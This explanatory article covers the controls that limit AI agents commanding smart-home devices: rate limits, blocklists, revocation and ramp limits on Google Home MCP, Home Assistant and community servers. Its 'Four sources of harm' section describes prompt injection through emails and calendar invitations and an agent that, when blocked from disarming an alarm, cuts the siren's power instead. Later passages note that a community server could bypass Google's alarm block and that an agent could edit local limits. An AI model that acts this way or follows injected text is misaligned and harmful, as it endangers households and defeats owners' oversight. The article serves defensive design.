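# Rate limits, blocked actions and revocable access for AI agents that control physical devices

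## What are these limits, and where do they sit between an AI agent and a device?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Until recently, nearly all of these actions took place inside computers, such as sending an email, editing a file or looking up a price. Households can now let an agent set the thermostat, switch the lights or look through the cameras. On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to a connection that lets outside agents, including Anthropic's Claude and the open-source agent OpenClaw, read and control the devices in a Google Home. Google warns in its setup guide of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent*). Home Assistant, free home-automation software that can run on a small computer in the house, offers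 a similar connection.

Platforms, the services or hubs that relay commands to devices, rely largely on three controls when they let agents in. A rate limit caps how many commands the platform accepts in a given time. A blocklist names the actions it refuses outright, most often unlocking a door. The owner can also revoke the agent's access entirely. Some platforms and agents add confirmation, which requires a person to approve a command or enter a code before it runs.

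### The path of one command

Suppose someone types "turn the heating to 20 °C" into an agent's chat window. A model reads and writes the text, and the application around it holds the conversation and connects to the outside world. Google Home and Home Assistant both accept that connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to find and call tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the application the "host" and a program that offers tools a "server". The host keeps a separate client for each server it connects to.

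The client fetches a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a description and a set of inputs. The model picks the tool for setting a temperature and fills in "living room" and "20". This request is a tool call, and other software has to carry it out. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Every program or piece of hardware that handles the request on its way to the radiator is therefore a possible enforcement point, meaning it could refuse the command whatever the agent intended.

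The agent's own application can apply the first limit by asking the user to approve a request. Claude asks permission before it calls Home Assistant's tools, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, recommends this step but does not require it, so a household that connects a different agent may never be asked.

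Some owners and companies put a gateway, a program through which all the traffic passes, between the agent and its servers. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes lists of allowed and denied tools, approval steps and a separate rate limit for each agent. The July 2026 revision of MCP made this easier by requiring requests sent over the web to carry the tool's name in a header, which machines along the route can read without opening the rest of the message. Model Context Protocol (2026) presented this as a way for gateways and rate limiters to count calls. However, a gateway that reads only the header can detect that the agent is changing a temperature but not the new value. Developers may copy some of a tool's arguments into headers, but the standard excludes decimal numbers, which Home Assistant uses to store target temperatures. The gateway therefore has to read the message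 itself to refuse a target of 35 °C.

The standard is firmer for the MCP server, which comes next. Servers must check inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, and have had to since the first version, Model Context Protocol (2024). The standard doesn't set the rate, so each developer picks one. The server also checks the agent's credential and may leave out of its list any tools the credential doesn't cover, so that an agent without permission for locks isn't offered an unlock tool.

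The server passes the call to the platform, which translates it into its own command. In Home Assistant, that command is "climate.set_temperature", with a target and a temperature. The target can be a whole area or floor, according to Home Assistant's *Set target temperature*, so one command can heat every room upstairs. Before acting, the platform checks that the temperature is within the range the thermostat accepts. Home Assistant took over this check from the separate device integrations in version 2024.8, according to its *Climate entity now validates temperature provided in action calls* (2024).

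The check can refuse reasonable requests and allow harmful ones. In *Thermostat temperature range*, a post on the Home Assistant forum, Sebastian described requesting 4.0 °C on radiators that can go that low and getting a refusal, with a message that the accepted range was 7 to 35. That range blocks a request for 200 °C but allows 35 °C in a baby's bedroom, because it describes the thermostat, not the room. Under MCP, such a refusal goes back to the model as an error message so that the model can correct itself and try again. This helps when the agent has made a mistake, but if something has turned the agent to a harmful purpose, the same message gives it the exact limit it can work up to.

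Finally, the command reaches the hub, which communicates with devices by radio, and then the device itself. Home Assistant often acts as the hub too. The device's built-in software is the last place where code can enforce a limit. ESPHome's *Thermostat Climate Controller*, a guide to open-source software for home-built devices, shows a cooling unit with a minimum off time of 300 seconds. Such a unit can start at most twelve times an hour, whether the commands come from a person, a timer or an agent. The device may also have a hardware limit that doesn't depend on code, such as the cut-out that breaks the circuit when a fan heater overheats.

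### The three controls

A rate limit is a cap on how many commands a platform accepts in a given time. SmartThings' *Rate Limits and Guardrails*, the developer rules for Samsung's smart-home platform, sets a limit of 60 requests a minute for the functions that manage apps. In a household, a platform might accept one thermostat change every ten minutes, so that an agent stuck in a loop between 19 and 21 °C switches the boiler six times an hour instead of six hundred. Platforms often choose their limits for reasons other than safety. Seam's *Rate limits and guardrails*, for a service through which software operates door locks, gives reliable service and predictable load as the purpose of its limits. It allows 15 unlock requests a minute on each lock, which would not prevent the single unlock a burglar needs.

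A blocklist names the actions that the platform refuses and allows everything else. An allowlist names the actions that the agent may take, and the platform refuses the rest. Google's ban on unlocking doors is a blocklist entry, and it holds whatever other permissions the user has granted, according to AI Central's *Agents At The Door*, a newsletter. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, a 2026 essay, writes both kinds of list for Home Assistant in Cedar, a language for access rules. One rule forbids the agent to use "lock.unlock" on any security device. Another permits it five actions on heating and lights, and Cedar denies any action that no rule permits. If a courier is at the door, the blocklist stops the agent from letting them in, even when the owner wants it to, so the owner has to do it by hand.

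Revocation means withdrawing an agent's permission to read or command devices. An agent connects with an access token, a digital credential that lets it send commands for a user until the token expires or someone revokes it. For Google Home, the user grants this access through OAuth, a standard way to give one program limited access to an account on another. According to Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move*, an agent cannot connect without that explicit permission. MCP keeps no continuing session, so the agent must send the token with each request, and a server that checks it every time against an up-to-date record can refuse the next request after a revocation. If a family disconnects an agent because it turns the heating up at night, the agent can send no more commands, but the thermostat stays wherever the last command left it.

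### Why a limit outside the model holds

An owner could also write "never unlock a door" into the agent's prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts. This often works, but the model receives the sentence in the same stream of text as the user's request, earlier tool results and any email or web page the agent has opened, which may contain an attacker's instructions. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes the problem as the absence of a hard boundary between data and instructions. It quotes the security researcher Simon Willison, who had followed the problem for more than two and a half years and still saw no "convincing mitigations". Even without an attacker, a model can misread the owner's instruction or decide that a case is an exception.

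A check in code compares the name of an action with a list and never processes the text that persuaded the model to request it. Suppose a forged email persuades the model that the fire brigade needs the front door open. The model writes an unlock request, the platform finds "lock.unlock" on its list of blocked actions, and the request fails, however convincing the email was.

That protection depends on where the check sits. In the design in *Childproofing the Control Plane*, the agent's own software consults the rules before each tool call. The agent can bypass this check if it can edit that software or holds a second credential for the house. A check at the platform prevents the first kind of bypass, but only if it covers every address the agent can use. Home Assistant's read-only option, for example, applies to its main MCP address but not to the separate addresses for individual sets of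 tools. The essay's design was also only a proposal, and the agent, the rules and the house were not yet connected.

A rule also depends on accurate information to work as intended. One of the essay's rules lets the agent warm the bedroom only in the evening when somebody is home, and the house relies on sensors to detect whether anyone is there. The essay also describes a bedroom light that stayed off because the presence sensor had counted the dog as a person.

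Home Assistant labels each tool with properties such as "read-only" or "destructive" to help the model decide when to call it. These labels are not limits because they don't block any calls. MCP requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied them.

### Four sources of harm

The most ordinary source of unwanted commands is the agent's own error. It picks the wrong room, confuses Fahrenheit with Celsius, or takes a loose request further than the user meant. *Childproofing the Control Plane* gives the example of "Make the house comfortable", which an agent with access to everything might carry out by unlocking a door for airflow. Because such an agent is not trying to get around the limits, a refusal will usually stop it.

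In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. The text can be in an email, on a web page or in a calendar invitation. Researchers used a calendar invitation in one demonstration on real household devices. Prompt injection lets an outsider choose the action and perhaps its timing, such as when the house is empty. AI Central reports that the US National Security Agency, in guidance on MCP published in June 2026, named prompt injection and uncontrolled automated actions as its primary concerns.

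An agent may also knowingly exceed its task, taking a step that it has the information to recognize as outside what the user asked for or allowed. Unlike an agent that has made an error, it persists when blocked. If the platform refuses to disarm an alarm, an agent trying to silence it might switch off the smart plug that powers the siren, and a blocklist of alarm functions would not catch that command.

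In the remaining case, the agent works correctly and a person misuses it. Constantin describes several things that Google's early testers built, including one that lets a parent ask what the children did when they got home and get clips in reply. A controlling partner could make the same request about another adult and get clips too. The command itself doesn't show that the request is abusive, and the person entitled to revoke the agent's access may be the one misusing it.

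### What changes when the effect is physical

Much damage inside a computer is reversible, since deleted files can be restored from a backup and edited documents have earlier versions. Leaked data is an exception. AI Central describes a breach, disclosed by Spain's data protection authority, in which an agent altered personal records and extracted invoice data. A backup can repair the records, but nobody can call back the copied invoices, or camera footage that has left a house. Backups don't help with a flooded room. An agent that opens a water valve by mistake can close it with one more command, but the floor and the ceiling of the flat below will still be wet.

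The neighbour in that flat never agreed to any of this, and neither did most of the people a household agent can affect. One person sets up the connection and accepts the terms, but children, guests, tenants and carers also live with the results. *Childproofing the Control Plane* begins its account of what can go wrong with a trivial case, a light that comes on automatically and wakes the owner's spouse, then points out that the same system controls the locks, alarm and cameras.

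Physical processes also continue on their own. A heater that an agent has set to 30 °C keeps heating after the owner revokes the agent's access, so a person or another system still has to bring it to a safe state, the condition in which a device does least harm if left alone. A portable heater's safe state is off, but turning off the central heating in an empty house during a hard frost can burst the pipes.

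## What do smart-home platforms allow, limit and forbid AI agents to do?

Google forbids outside agents from taking certain actions and lets the household adjust little else. Home Assistant has no forbidden actions and gives a newly connected agent access to everything, leaving the owner to remove access to whatever the agent shouldn't touch.

### Google Home

Google's Home MCP server offers agents five tools, according to Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026). Four are read-only and return the homes on an account, the devices in each home, their current states, and their past states and events. The fifth, "run_home_actions", carries out every kind of command, from switching off the outdoor lights to changing the thermostat.

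A gateway that reads only tool names is less useful when a single tool handles every command. The name is "run_home_actions" whether the agent is dimming a lamp or setting the heating to 30 °C. The gateway can block the tool and leave the agent with read-only access, but it can't allow lamp commands while blocking heating commands.

Agents probably can't create automations through Google's Home MCP yet. Automations are rules that the platform stores and runs by itself, such as "turn on the porch light at sunset". AI Central reports that Home MCP doesn't support them and that Google is keeping them for a later update, and none of Home MCP's five tools creates one. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, includes automations among the things an agent could do with a home's event history. It may have had Home Assistant in mind, since the same article describes how Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a journalist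 at The Verge, used Claude to build automations there. An agent can still get a similar effect on Google Home if its own software runs it at intervals to check the house and send a command when needed. Those commands end when someone disconnects the agent, whereas a stored automation could keep running without it.

Reports of the launch agree that agents cannot unlock doors but differ on what else Google blocks. Tom's Guide adds opening garage doors and disarming security alarms. Mynavi News and Xataka report a ban on sensitive actions and give unlocking doors as the example, while Constantin and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* mention only doors. A ban on sensitive actions could well cover garage doors and alarms, but no other report confirms that it does. Because some garages have an inner door to the house that people leave unlocked, an owner with a motorised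 garage door should assume that an agent can open it until they have asked the agent to try and seen the request fail.

Google used to give AI less access to security devices. When it first added home controls to the app for Gemini, its AI assistant, Gemini could adjust lights, heating, window coverings, TVs and speakers. For cameras, locks, gates and doors, the app sent users to Google Home instead, according to APH Networks' *Google is building smart home controls into Gemini*, a repost from The Verge. Home MCP now lets outside agents summarise camera footage and check whether the house is locked. But Google has become stricter about unlocking doors. Its older rule for device makers required a second check on the user before a door unlocked, though makers could let users opt out, as 9to5Google reported. Owners cannot opt out of the ban on agents unlocking doors.

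A connected agent can read data from every device in the home, including its event history, according to Constantin. Google's early testers used that history to count a week's loads of laundry and to find out how long the lights had stayed on. Some had their agents announce the end of a long task through a Google Home speaker, and others had them build a dashboard to replace the Google Home app's screen. A household manager must separately authorise access to the Nest cameras' familiar-face data, and at least one compatible camera must already have facial recognition switched on, AI Central reports. These conditions don't stop an agent from summarising what the cameras recorded.

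Google has built rate limits into Home MCP, but coverage of the launch gives no figure for them. Developers who use Google's Home APIs, which let software work with Google Home, can see their limits in their Google Cloud project and request higher ones if their app's legitimate traffic needs them, according to Google's *Quota management*. Home MCP users also have to create a Google Cloud project and switch on the Home API in it, so their limits may appear there too. However, Google wrote that guidance before Home MCP existed, and it's unclear whether it applies.

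Google does publish a figure for an older interface, Home Graph, through which device makers' cloud services report the state of their devices to Google. Google's *Smart Home quotas and limits* sets the default at 6,000 requests per 60 seconds for each maker's integration. A thermostat that reported a change every second would use 1% of that allowance. The limit protects Google's servers from overload. Google varies it with the resources available and the user's history, and can change it without notice. If Google has sized Home MCP's limits for the same purpose, they will do little to protect a boiler. An owner can't tell from the published material whether it has.

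Connecting an agent takes some technical skill. The user creates a Google Cloud project, obtains approval for Home MCP, switches on the Home API and sets up a consent screen. They also need an ID and a secret for the agent, plus the web address where Google should send the user after sign-in. They then publish the result as an app, sign in and grant access. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, but Constantin found that the prompt Google supplies still pointed to a test server.

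An agent that has configured the Cloud project may still be able to change it, and the project holds the agent's credentials and possibly its rate limit. An owner who lets an agent do this setup should check afterwards that the agent no longer has access to the project.

For now, the service is open only to subscribers in the United States who pay $20 a month or $200 a year for Google Home Premium Advanced, and it works only in English. Google told Xataka that it hasn't decided whether or when to extend it to other plans or countries.

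Alongside the warning about "undesired" behaviour, Taylor Lehman, the product manager who announced Home MCP, tells users to read Google's developer policies and terms of service before they connect an agent, according to Digital Trends. Google applies those policies to every integration with its developer platform, including the project behind it. A household that creates its own project therefore takes on a role usually held by a software company.

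### Home Assistant

Home Assistant groups its tools into sets, and two matter most. "Device control" gives an agent the same tools as the platform's voice assistant and lets it see and control only the entities that the owner has exposed. An entity is Home Assistant's name for a device or one of its functions, such as the front door lock or that lock's battery level. The other set, also called "Home Assistant", lets an agent read all entities, logs and history and perform any action.

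By default, the main web address that Home Assistant recommends for agents exposes every set. Unlocking a door is an ordinary action on this platform, so an agent connected this way can do it if the house has a smart lock. The documentation for the connection makes no exception for locks and describes no limit on how often an agent may send commands. The closest thing to a limit is an optional ban on network addresses after repeated failed sign-ins, which doesn't affect an agent that has signed in properly.

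The default also covers tools added later. Home Assistant's integrations, which are add-on software for particular devices and services, can bring their own sets of tools. When the option to expose all tools is on, an owner who connects an agent and later installs such an integration gives the agent the new tools without making a separate decision. The option stays off in households that set up the connection before Home Assistant introduced it, so two homes running the same version can give agents very different levels of access.

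By default, Home Assistant requires an administrator account to connect an agent at the main address. This prevents a child or lodger with an ordinary account from connecting one there, but it also means the agent works under the most powerful kind of account in the house.

An owner who wants an agent to control only the lights and heating can switch off the option that exposes all tools, select only Device control, and check which entities are exposed. Voice assistants use the same list, so if the owner exposed the front-door lock a year ago to lock up by voice, the agent now has access to it too. This may be riskier than voice control, because the people speaking to the voice assistant are mostly family, while an agent may also read email from strangers.

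Like the read-only option, these settings don't apply at the separate addresses for individual sets of tools. An agent signed in as an administrator could therefore go to the address for the full set and perform any action. Of the separate addresses, only the one for Device control accepts an ordinary account, so it is more secure to give the agent an ordinary account and connect it to that address. The agent then has no access to logs and full history, which it would need to work out why an automation failed.

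The main address has a read-only option, off by default, that gives the agent only tools marked as making no changes. An owner who also wants to restrict the agent to exposed entities has to select Device control at the main address instead of using the Device control set's own address.

On paper, Home Assistant supports a wider range of agents than Google does. It gives instructions for Claude, ChatGPT and the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, and does not require a particular subscription or restrict access by country. A cloud-based agent can reach the house only if the owner makes their Home Assistant server accessible from the internet, through the paid Home Assistant Cloud service or by other means. This applies to Claude even when used through the desktop app. Codex can use an address inside the home network, so the server doesn't have to be opened to the internet.

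### Amazon, Apple and Samsung

According to Tom's Guide, choosing a smart-home system has usually meant choosing its assistant too. Amazon's system centres on its AI assistant, Alexa+, and Apple Home relies entirely on Siri and Apple's own software frameworks. If that is still accurate, an outside agent has no direct equivalent of Home MCP for Apple Home, and the limits that matter there are the ones Apple sets for Siri. Tom's Guide doesn't cover blocked actions, rate limits or read access on either platform, so it doesn't provide enough detail for a direct comparison with Google.

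Samsung's limit on SmartThings app-management requests, described earlier, doesn't cap how often an agent could switch a lamp or restrict which actions it may take.

### Servers that volunteers have written

Households outside the United States can't use Home MCP yet, but someone may already have written another server for their devices. One example is *Google Home / Nest MCP Server*, published on PyPI, a public index of Python software. It reaches Google's Nest devices through an older Google interface and has fifteen tools, eight that only read and seven that can change something, such as a thermostat's mode. Those seven work only if the owner turns on a setting that the sample configuration leaves off, according to the project's entry on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

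The server's documentation also gives a limit of five commands a minute for each device. This is much more useful to a household than the limit of 6,000 requests a minute, because the owner can work out that one thermostat could receive at most 300 commands an hour, which is still far more than anyone needs. The total grows with the number of devices, so a home with ten could receive 50 commands a minute.

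An agent can't remove the limit if Google's interface enforces it. If the server enforces it on the owner's computer, a coding agent that edits files there may be able to change it. Such an agent may be able to change the write switch in the same way.

A community server for Home Assistant, catalogued by the security company Socket, protects the house differently in its two modes. In direct mode, the server connects straight to the house, "the MCP is the only guard", and it refuses changes until the owner sets a switch. In the other mode, a service between the agent and the house checks an access key that carries specific permissions. The owner can still set the local switches, but the protection no longer depends on them.

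Some developers leave out control functions altogether. Glama's *Nara Home MCP*, an entry in a directory of MCP servers, describes a server for Home Assistant with 43 tools that read states, history, logs and dashboards. The server cannot send commands to devices, so an agent has no control function to turn on. However, the project's older versions, which included control tools, remain available in its public history.

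Other volunteers have built tools that go further than Google's. Glama's *Nest Protect MCP Server* describes tools that silence an active smoke or carbon monoxide alarm for 30 to 300 seconds. Other tools arm or disarm Nest Guard, the keypad and hub of Google's former home-security system, and the passcode is optional. The server may not do everything the page describes. But if it does, and if Tom's Guide is right that Home MCP blocks agents from disarming alarms, an agent could use this server to get around Google's block.

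### Reasons and criticism

Google has said more about why it gave agents access than about how it chose the limits. Home MCP gives an agent "real-world physical context", Lehman wrote in the announcement that Constantin quotes. Google treats unlocking a door as a sensitive action, but the launch reports include no rule for deciding whether opening a garage or turning off a freezer also counts. Home Assistant says older set-ups keep their narrower settings so that existing connections still work, but it doesn't explain why new set-ups start with everything exposed.

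According to Xataka, Tuohy thinks the main change is that agents now have access to the home's underlying data and control layer, not that an app can switch a light. That access is a good argument for the product, since an agent with the history can work out why a device keeps failing. It also explains why a short blocklist still lets agents do so much.

Critics have focused on MCP itself. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* reports that many experts have warned of serious security flaws in it, such as a lack of enforced authentication, and that data breaches have followed. MCP leaves authentication optional, but Google and Home Assistant both require the user to sign in before an agent can connect. The criticism applies more to small community servers, whose authors decide whether to require authentication.

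AI Central objects that MCP defines no roles, so it has no built-in way to give an agent a guest's permissions instead of the owner's. Home Assistant offers a rough version of roles through its two kinds of account. The launch reports on Home MCP describe only one finer division of access, a separate permission for familiar faces. Google Home owners therefore have few permissions to grant separately, which makes it difficult to follow Digital Trends' advice to hand over the keys "one permission at a time."

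The newsletter also cites an attack on postmark-mcp, a legitimate software package until someone added code that secretly copied the emails it handled. A household that installs a volunteer's server for its cameras takes the same kind of risk with every update. The US National Security Agency's guidance recommends vetting servers carefully, separating them by level of trust and filtering outgoing connections. AI Central complains that Google's early-access product leaves households to approximate these measures themselves. Google reduces the work by running its own server, which a family doesn't have to vet. But the family still chooses the agent, and in its warning, Google attributes much of the uncertainty to the agent.

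Before the owner changes any settings, the connections compare as follows.

| Connection | Actions refused | Rate limit | Default scope | Read access | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Home MCP | Unlocking doors; Tom's Guide adds opening garage doors and disarming alarms | Yes, but no figure in launch reports | Every connected device, apart from the refused actions | Device states, event history and camera summaries; familiar faces need separate permission | US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, in English |
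| Home Assistant, main address | None documented | None documented | Every set of tools, including any action | All entities, logs and history | Administrator accounts |
| Home Assistant, Device control address | Anything involving an entity the owner hasn't exposed | None documented | Exposed entities | Exposed entities | Any account in the house |
| Community server for Nest devices | All changes, until the owner turns on the write switch | 5 commands a minute per device | Read-only in the sample configuration | Nest device states and recent events | Anyone with a linked Nest device and Google Cloud credentials |
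| Nara Home, for Home Assistant | All changes | None needed for commands | Read-only | States, history, logs and dashboards | Anyone who installs it for their own Home Assistant |

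## How does a rate limit bound harm, and how should it be set?

How much harm an agent could do before somebody stopped it depends on its rate limit, how the platform counts commands, how long the agent keeps sending them and how much harm each one does. An owner can't judge the total from the rate limit alone, even though five commands a minute for each device looks strict beside 6,000 requests a minute. Network engineers worked out the counting decades ago for packets of data, and the same arithmetic applies to commands sent to a thermostat.

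### The token bucket

*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter in an online networking textbook, describes an imaginary bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate, r, up to its capacity, b. Each command removes one token, and a command sent when the bucket is empty breaks the limit.

For example, a bucket might hold 10 tokens and gain 5 a minute. At noon it is full, and an agent sends 12 commands within a second. Ten go through, which empties the bucket, and the platform refuses the other 2. By 12:01 the bucket has 5 tokens. The agent sends 3 commands, which leaves 2 tokens, and then sends nothing. The bucket has 7 tokens at 12:02 and 10 at 12:03, because it can't hold more than 10.

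The bucket's capacity allows for uneven use. "Goodnight" might switch off nine lamps at once and be the only request of the evening. A limiter that required twelve seconds between commands would take more than a minute and a half to darken the house. The bucket lets all nine commands through together and still limits the long-run average to five a minute.

According to the textbook chapter, a limiter can drop an excess packet, delay it until a token is free, or mark it for lower priority. For household devices, dropping is safer than delaying. If an agent sends 60 heating changes at once and the platform queues the excess, the last one runs ten minutes later. If the owner disconnects the agent after three minutes, the heating may keep changing unless the platform also clears the queue.

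The platform accepts at most b + rT commands in any period of length T. The bucket never holds more than b tokens, so it has at most b when the period begins, and it gains at most rT during the period. Each accepted command uses one token, and the bucket can't go below zero. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997), an internet standard, states the same bound for data and requires it to hold "over all time periods".

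### Other ways of counting

The simplest alternative is a fixed window, in which the platform counts commands each minute and resets the counter when the next one starts. With a limit of five, an agent can send five commands at 12:00:59 and five more at 12:01:01. Scrimba's programming lesson *fixed window counters* reports that a fixed window with a limit of 100 let through 200 requests sent across a boundary. An attacker can find the window's length by watching when the counter resets.

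At any moment, a sliding window counts the commands from the previous 60 seconds. The exact version, which stores the time of every request, let through 100 requests in the same comparison. A version that stores less estimates the count from the current and previous counters, and it let through 101. Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* explains that the company chose the estimate, partly because a bucket's two settings are "not always easy to tune properly".

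Over a long period, the choice between a fixed and a sliding window makes little difference. In half an hour, a fixed window of five commands a minute allows at most 155 commands, and an exact sliding window allows 150. The formula b + rT is also an upper bound for the sliding window. Jiang (2026), in *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, proves that traffic with at most N packets in any interval of a given length also fits a bucket that holds N tokens and gains N tokens per interval of that length.

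A cooldown makes a device wait a set time after each command. By Jiang's result, a ten-minute cooldown is exactly equivalent to a bucket that holds one token and gains one every ten minutes. A cooldown suits a boiler, which shouldn't switch on and off in quick succession, better than a lamp. It is also the most irritating limit for a person who types 25 °C instead of 21 °C and has to wait ten minutes to correct it.

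### From commands to harm

The period that matters for safety is the exposure time, which runs from the first harmful command until someone has noticed and access has stopped. If the limit allows a burst of b = 10 commands plus r = 5 a minute, at most 10 + 5 × 30 = 160 commands get through in an exposure time of 30 minutes. Multiplying that number by the most harm one command can do gives a ceiling on the total harm. If each command makes a pet feeder drop 10 grams of dry food, the ceiling is 1.6 kilograms, or whatever the hopper holds if that is less.

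Exposure time is the least certain figure in the calculation, and it can vary far more than the settings do. The same feeder could run all night while its owner sleeps, or from Friday to Sunday while the family is away. Rounded down to whole commands, the ceilings are:

| Limit | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 10, r = 5 a minute | 35 | 160 | 2,410 | 14,410 |
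| b = 4, r = 2 an hour | 4 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| b = 1, r = 6 an hour (ten-minute cooldown) | 1 | 4 | 49 | 289 |

In the first five minutes the cooldown is the strictest of the three limits, but over a night it allows more than twice as many commands as the bucket of four. Refill rate matters more than capacity unless someone is watching. An owner who sets a limit by imagining half an hour of trouble on a weekday evening will probably set the refill rate too high.

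A limiter can also shorten the exposure time by alerting someone when it refuses a command. Google advises developers who use its Home APIs to notify users when a quota temporarily restricts their actions, and to set up an alert for themselves at a threshold such as 80% of the quota. Under the first limit in the table, an agent stuck in a loop would have a command refused within seconds. If the owner were alerted at that first refusal and disconnected the agent three minutes later, at most 25 commands would have gone through.

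This works much less well against an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. If the agent sends exactly five commands a minute, none are refused, and 150 still get through in half an hour. It gives up only the initial burst by staying under the limit. An alert at 80% of the limit would catch that pace but not three commands a minute, which still adds up to 90 in half an hour.

### One command, or one setting

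A rate limit cannot bound harm below what a single command can do, because a limiter that allows any commands must allow the first. Once one command has unlocked a door, repeating it adds no harm. Similarly, Seam lets software create up to ten access codes a minute on each lock, but a stranger needs only one, and may be able to use it for as long as it stays valid.

Such a code is a state that persists. The agent acts once, and the harm grows with time instead of with the number of commands. If an agent switches on a 2-kilowatt heater through a smart plug at six on Friday evening and the family comes home at six on Sunday evening, the heater can use 96 kilowatt-hours and be a fire risk for 48 hours, all from one command that any workable rate limit would accept. An agent that switched the heater on and off 100 times over the weekend might have done less harm.

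The multiplier here should be the time until someone returns the device to its earlier state. That can be longer than the exposure time, because revoking the agent's access doesn't turn off a heater it has already turned on.

Settings that expire can make the rate limit useful again, because an agent has to keep sending commands to maintain them. The community server for Nest devices, groupthink-dev's *google-home-blade-mcp*, lists camera streams as five-minute sessions that software can extend. If each start or extension is a separate command, an agent needs 96 of them to watch a living room for eight hours. A bucket that holds one token and gains two an hour would allow 17 commands in that time, or at most 85 minutes of video. An owner could do the same for a heater by having the platform switch it off an hour after the agent's last command.

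A system can also cap how many such states exist at once. SmartThings separates a "rate limit", which caps throughput, from a "guardrail", which caps the number of instances, such as 100 installed apps in one location. A guardrail on guest codes could limit a lock to two at a time, however long the agent ran, but either code could still cause harm.

### Ramp limits

For quantities that change gradually, such as temperature, brightness or speaker volume, a platform can limit the speed of change directly. A ramp limit of 1 °C an hour on a thermostat's target lets an agent move it by at most 8 °C in eight hours, however many commands it sends. That could still take a bedroom from 18 °C to 26 °C overnight, which is unpleasant and may be dangerous for a baby.

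Google's *Product Review Guidelines* for apps that control Nest thermostats give a range of 9 to 32 °C, so without the ramp a single command could raise the target from 18 to 32 °C. At 1 °C an hour, the same change would take 14 hours, and somebody would probably notice the heat before then. But if the house were empty for a weekend, the ramp would only delay the rise to 32 °C, so the owner also needs a narrower range. If the agent's commands had to stay between 16 and 23 °C, the target could rise only 5 °C from 18 °C, however long the family was away.

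A cap on the size of each change is easier to program, but it limits speed only when combined with a rate limit. An agent allowed 1 °C per command under the bucket of ten could move the target by 10 °C immediately. With a one-hour cooldown instead, it could send nine commands in eight hours and move the target by 9 °C.

A ramp on a thermostat's target temperature doesn't limit changes of mode. Google's guidelines list the modes as heat, cool, heat-cool, off and eco. If an agent selects "off" on a freezing night, the house cools as fast as its insulation allows, even if the target stays the same. The platform therefore has to treat a change of mode as a separate action with its own limit. The owner also has to remember the fan heater on the smart plug, which has no target to ramp.

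Ramps also slow down changes people want. A family that returns to a house at 12 °C doesn't want to wait eight hours for it to reach 20 °C, so the ramp should apply to the agent's commands but not to changes made at the wall thermostat. Locks and garage doors gain little from ramps, since being partly unlocked or partly open isn't a useful intermediate state. For robots and vehicles, limits on speed and force are a closer equivalent.

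### Quotas that protect servers

Most published limits on smart-home platforms are based on how much traffic the company's computers can handle, not on potential harm. For example, Google's default limit is 6,000 requests a minute for each maker's integration, although it doesn't count an agent's commands. If a platform applied that figure to commands, an agent could send 180,000 in half an hour, over a thousand times the 160 in the earlier example.

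The limit for Google's Home APIs is higher still, at 30,000 queries a minute for each Google Cloud project, and Google says its purpose is service reliability. That is tight for an app with a million users, who all share the quota. But Home MCP users create their own projects, so if the same quota applied there, a single household would have all 500 queries a second to itself. Google raises the quota for busy apps on request, which is a reasonable way to manage server load, but growth in an app's traffic is no reason to let one bedroom receive more heating commands.

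A service quota can also make a physical problem harder to notice. When an integration goes over its limit, Google drops some of its status reports, and the Google Home app then shows outdated information. An owner who is away from home might read in the app that the living room is at 19 °C when it is at 28 °C, and so do nothing. In that case the quota has lengthened the exposure time.

The Nest limits come closer to what a household needs. Google accepts at most 5 commands a minute and 100 an hour for one thermostat, and 30 a minute and 100 an hour for a camera or doorbell. It sets these limits to protect the devices' batteries, which is at least a physical reason. The community server's documentation gives a limit of five a minute, which would allow 300 commands an hour to a thermostat, three times Google's hourly limit. Google sets no per-device limit for Nest device types it doesn't list.

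### Choosing the numbers

To set a safety limit, the owner divides the total harm they can tolerate over a period T by the harm per command, then picks the capacity b and refill rate r so that b + rT is at most the result. Suppose a cat can safely eat 100 grams of extra food overnight and each portion is 10 grams. The feeder may then drop at most ten portions in eight hours. If b is two, the refill can supply the other eight, so r is one portion an hour.

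The limit also has to leave room for ordinary use, which can be estimated from the agent's own records. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts an agent's tool calls, the calls that change something, and the text it processes during a task. For each kind of task, the monitor sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of past runs in which nothing went wrong. An owner could set a limit the same way from a month of logs, though a limit at the 95th percentile of daily use would interrupt the agent on one or two normal days a month.

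Du and colleagues made these thresholds soft. When an agent reaches one, the monitor holds the call, asks the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. An agent that keeps going can push a threshold of 20 calls past 150 after five interventions. That is sensible for an office task that runs longer than expected, but it removes the fixed ceiling that makes a rate limit useful for a heater. On DTap, the hardest of four sets of simulated attacks, the full system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%. That system also enforces the user's explicit instructions and a list of permitted tools, so the tests don't show how much the thresholds contributed.

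A per-task limit caps the total number of commands however long the exposure lasts, while a per-minute limit allows more commands every minute. If an owner asks an agent to turn off the downstairs lights and the request comes with a budget of ten commands, an injected instruction can trigger at most ten. A per-task limit is harder to apply to an agent that checks the house unprompted every 15 minutes, because each check could count as a new task with a new budget.

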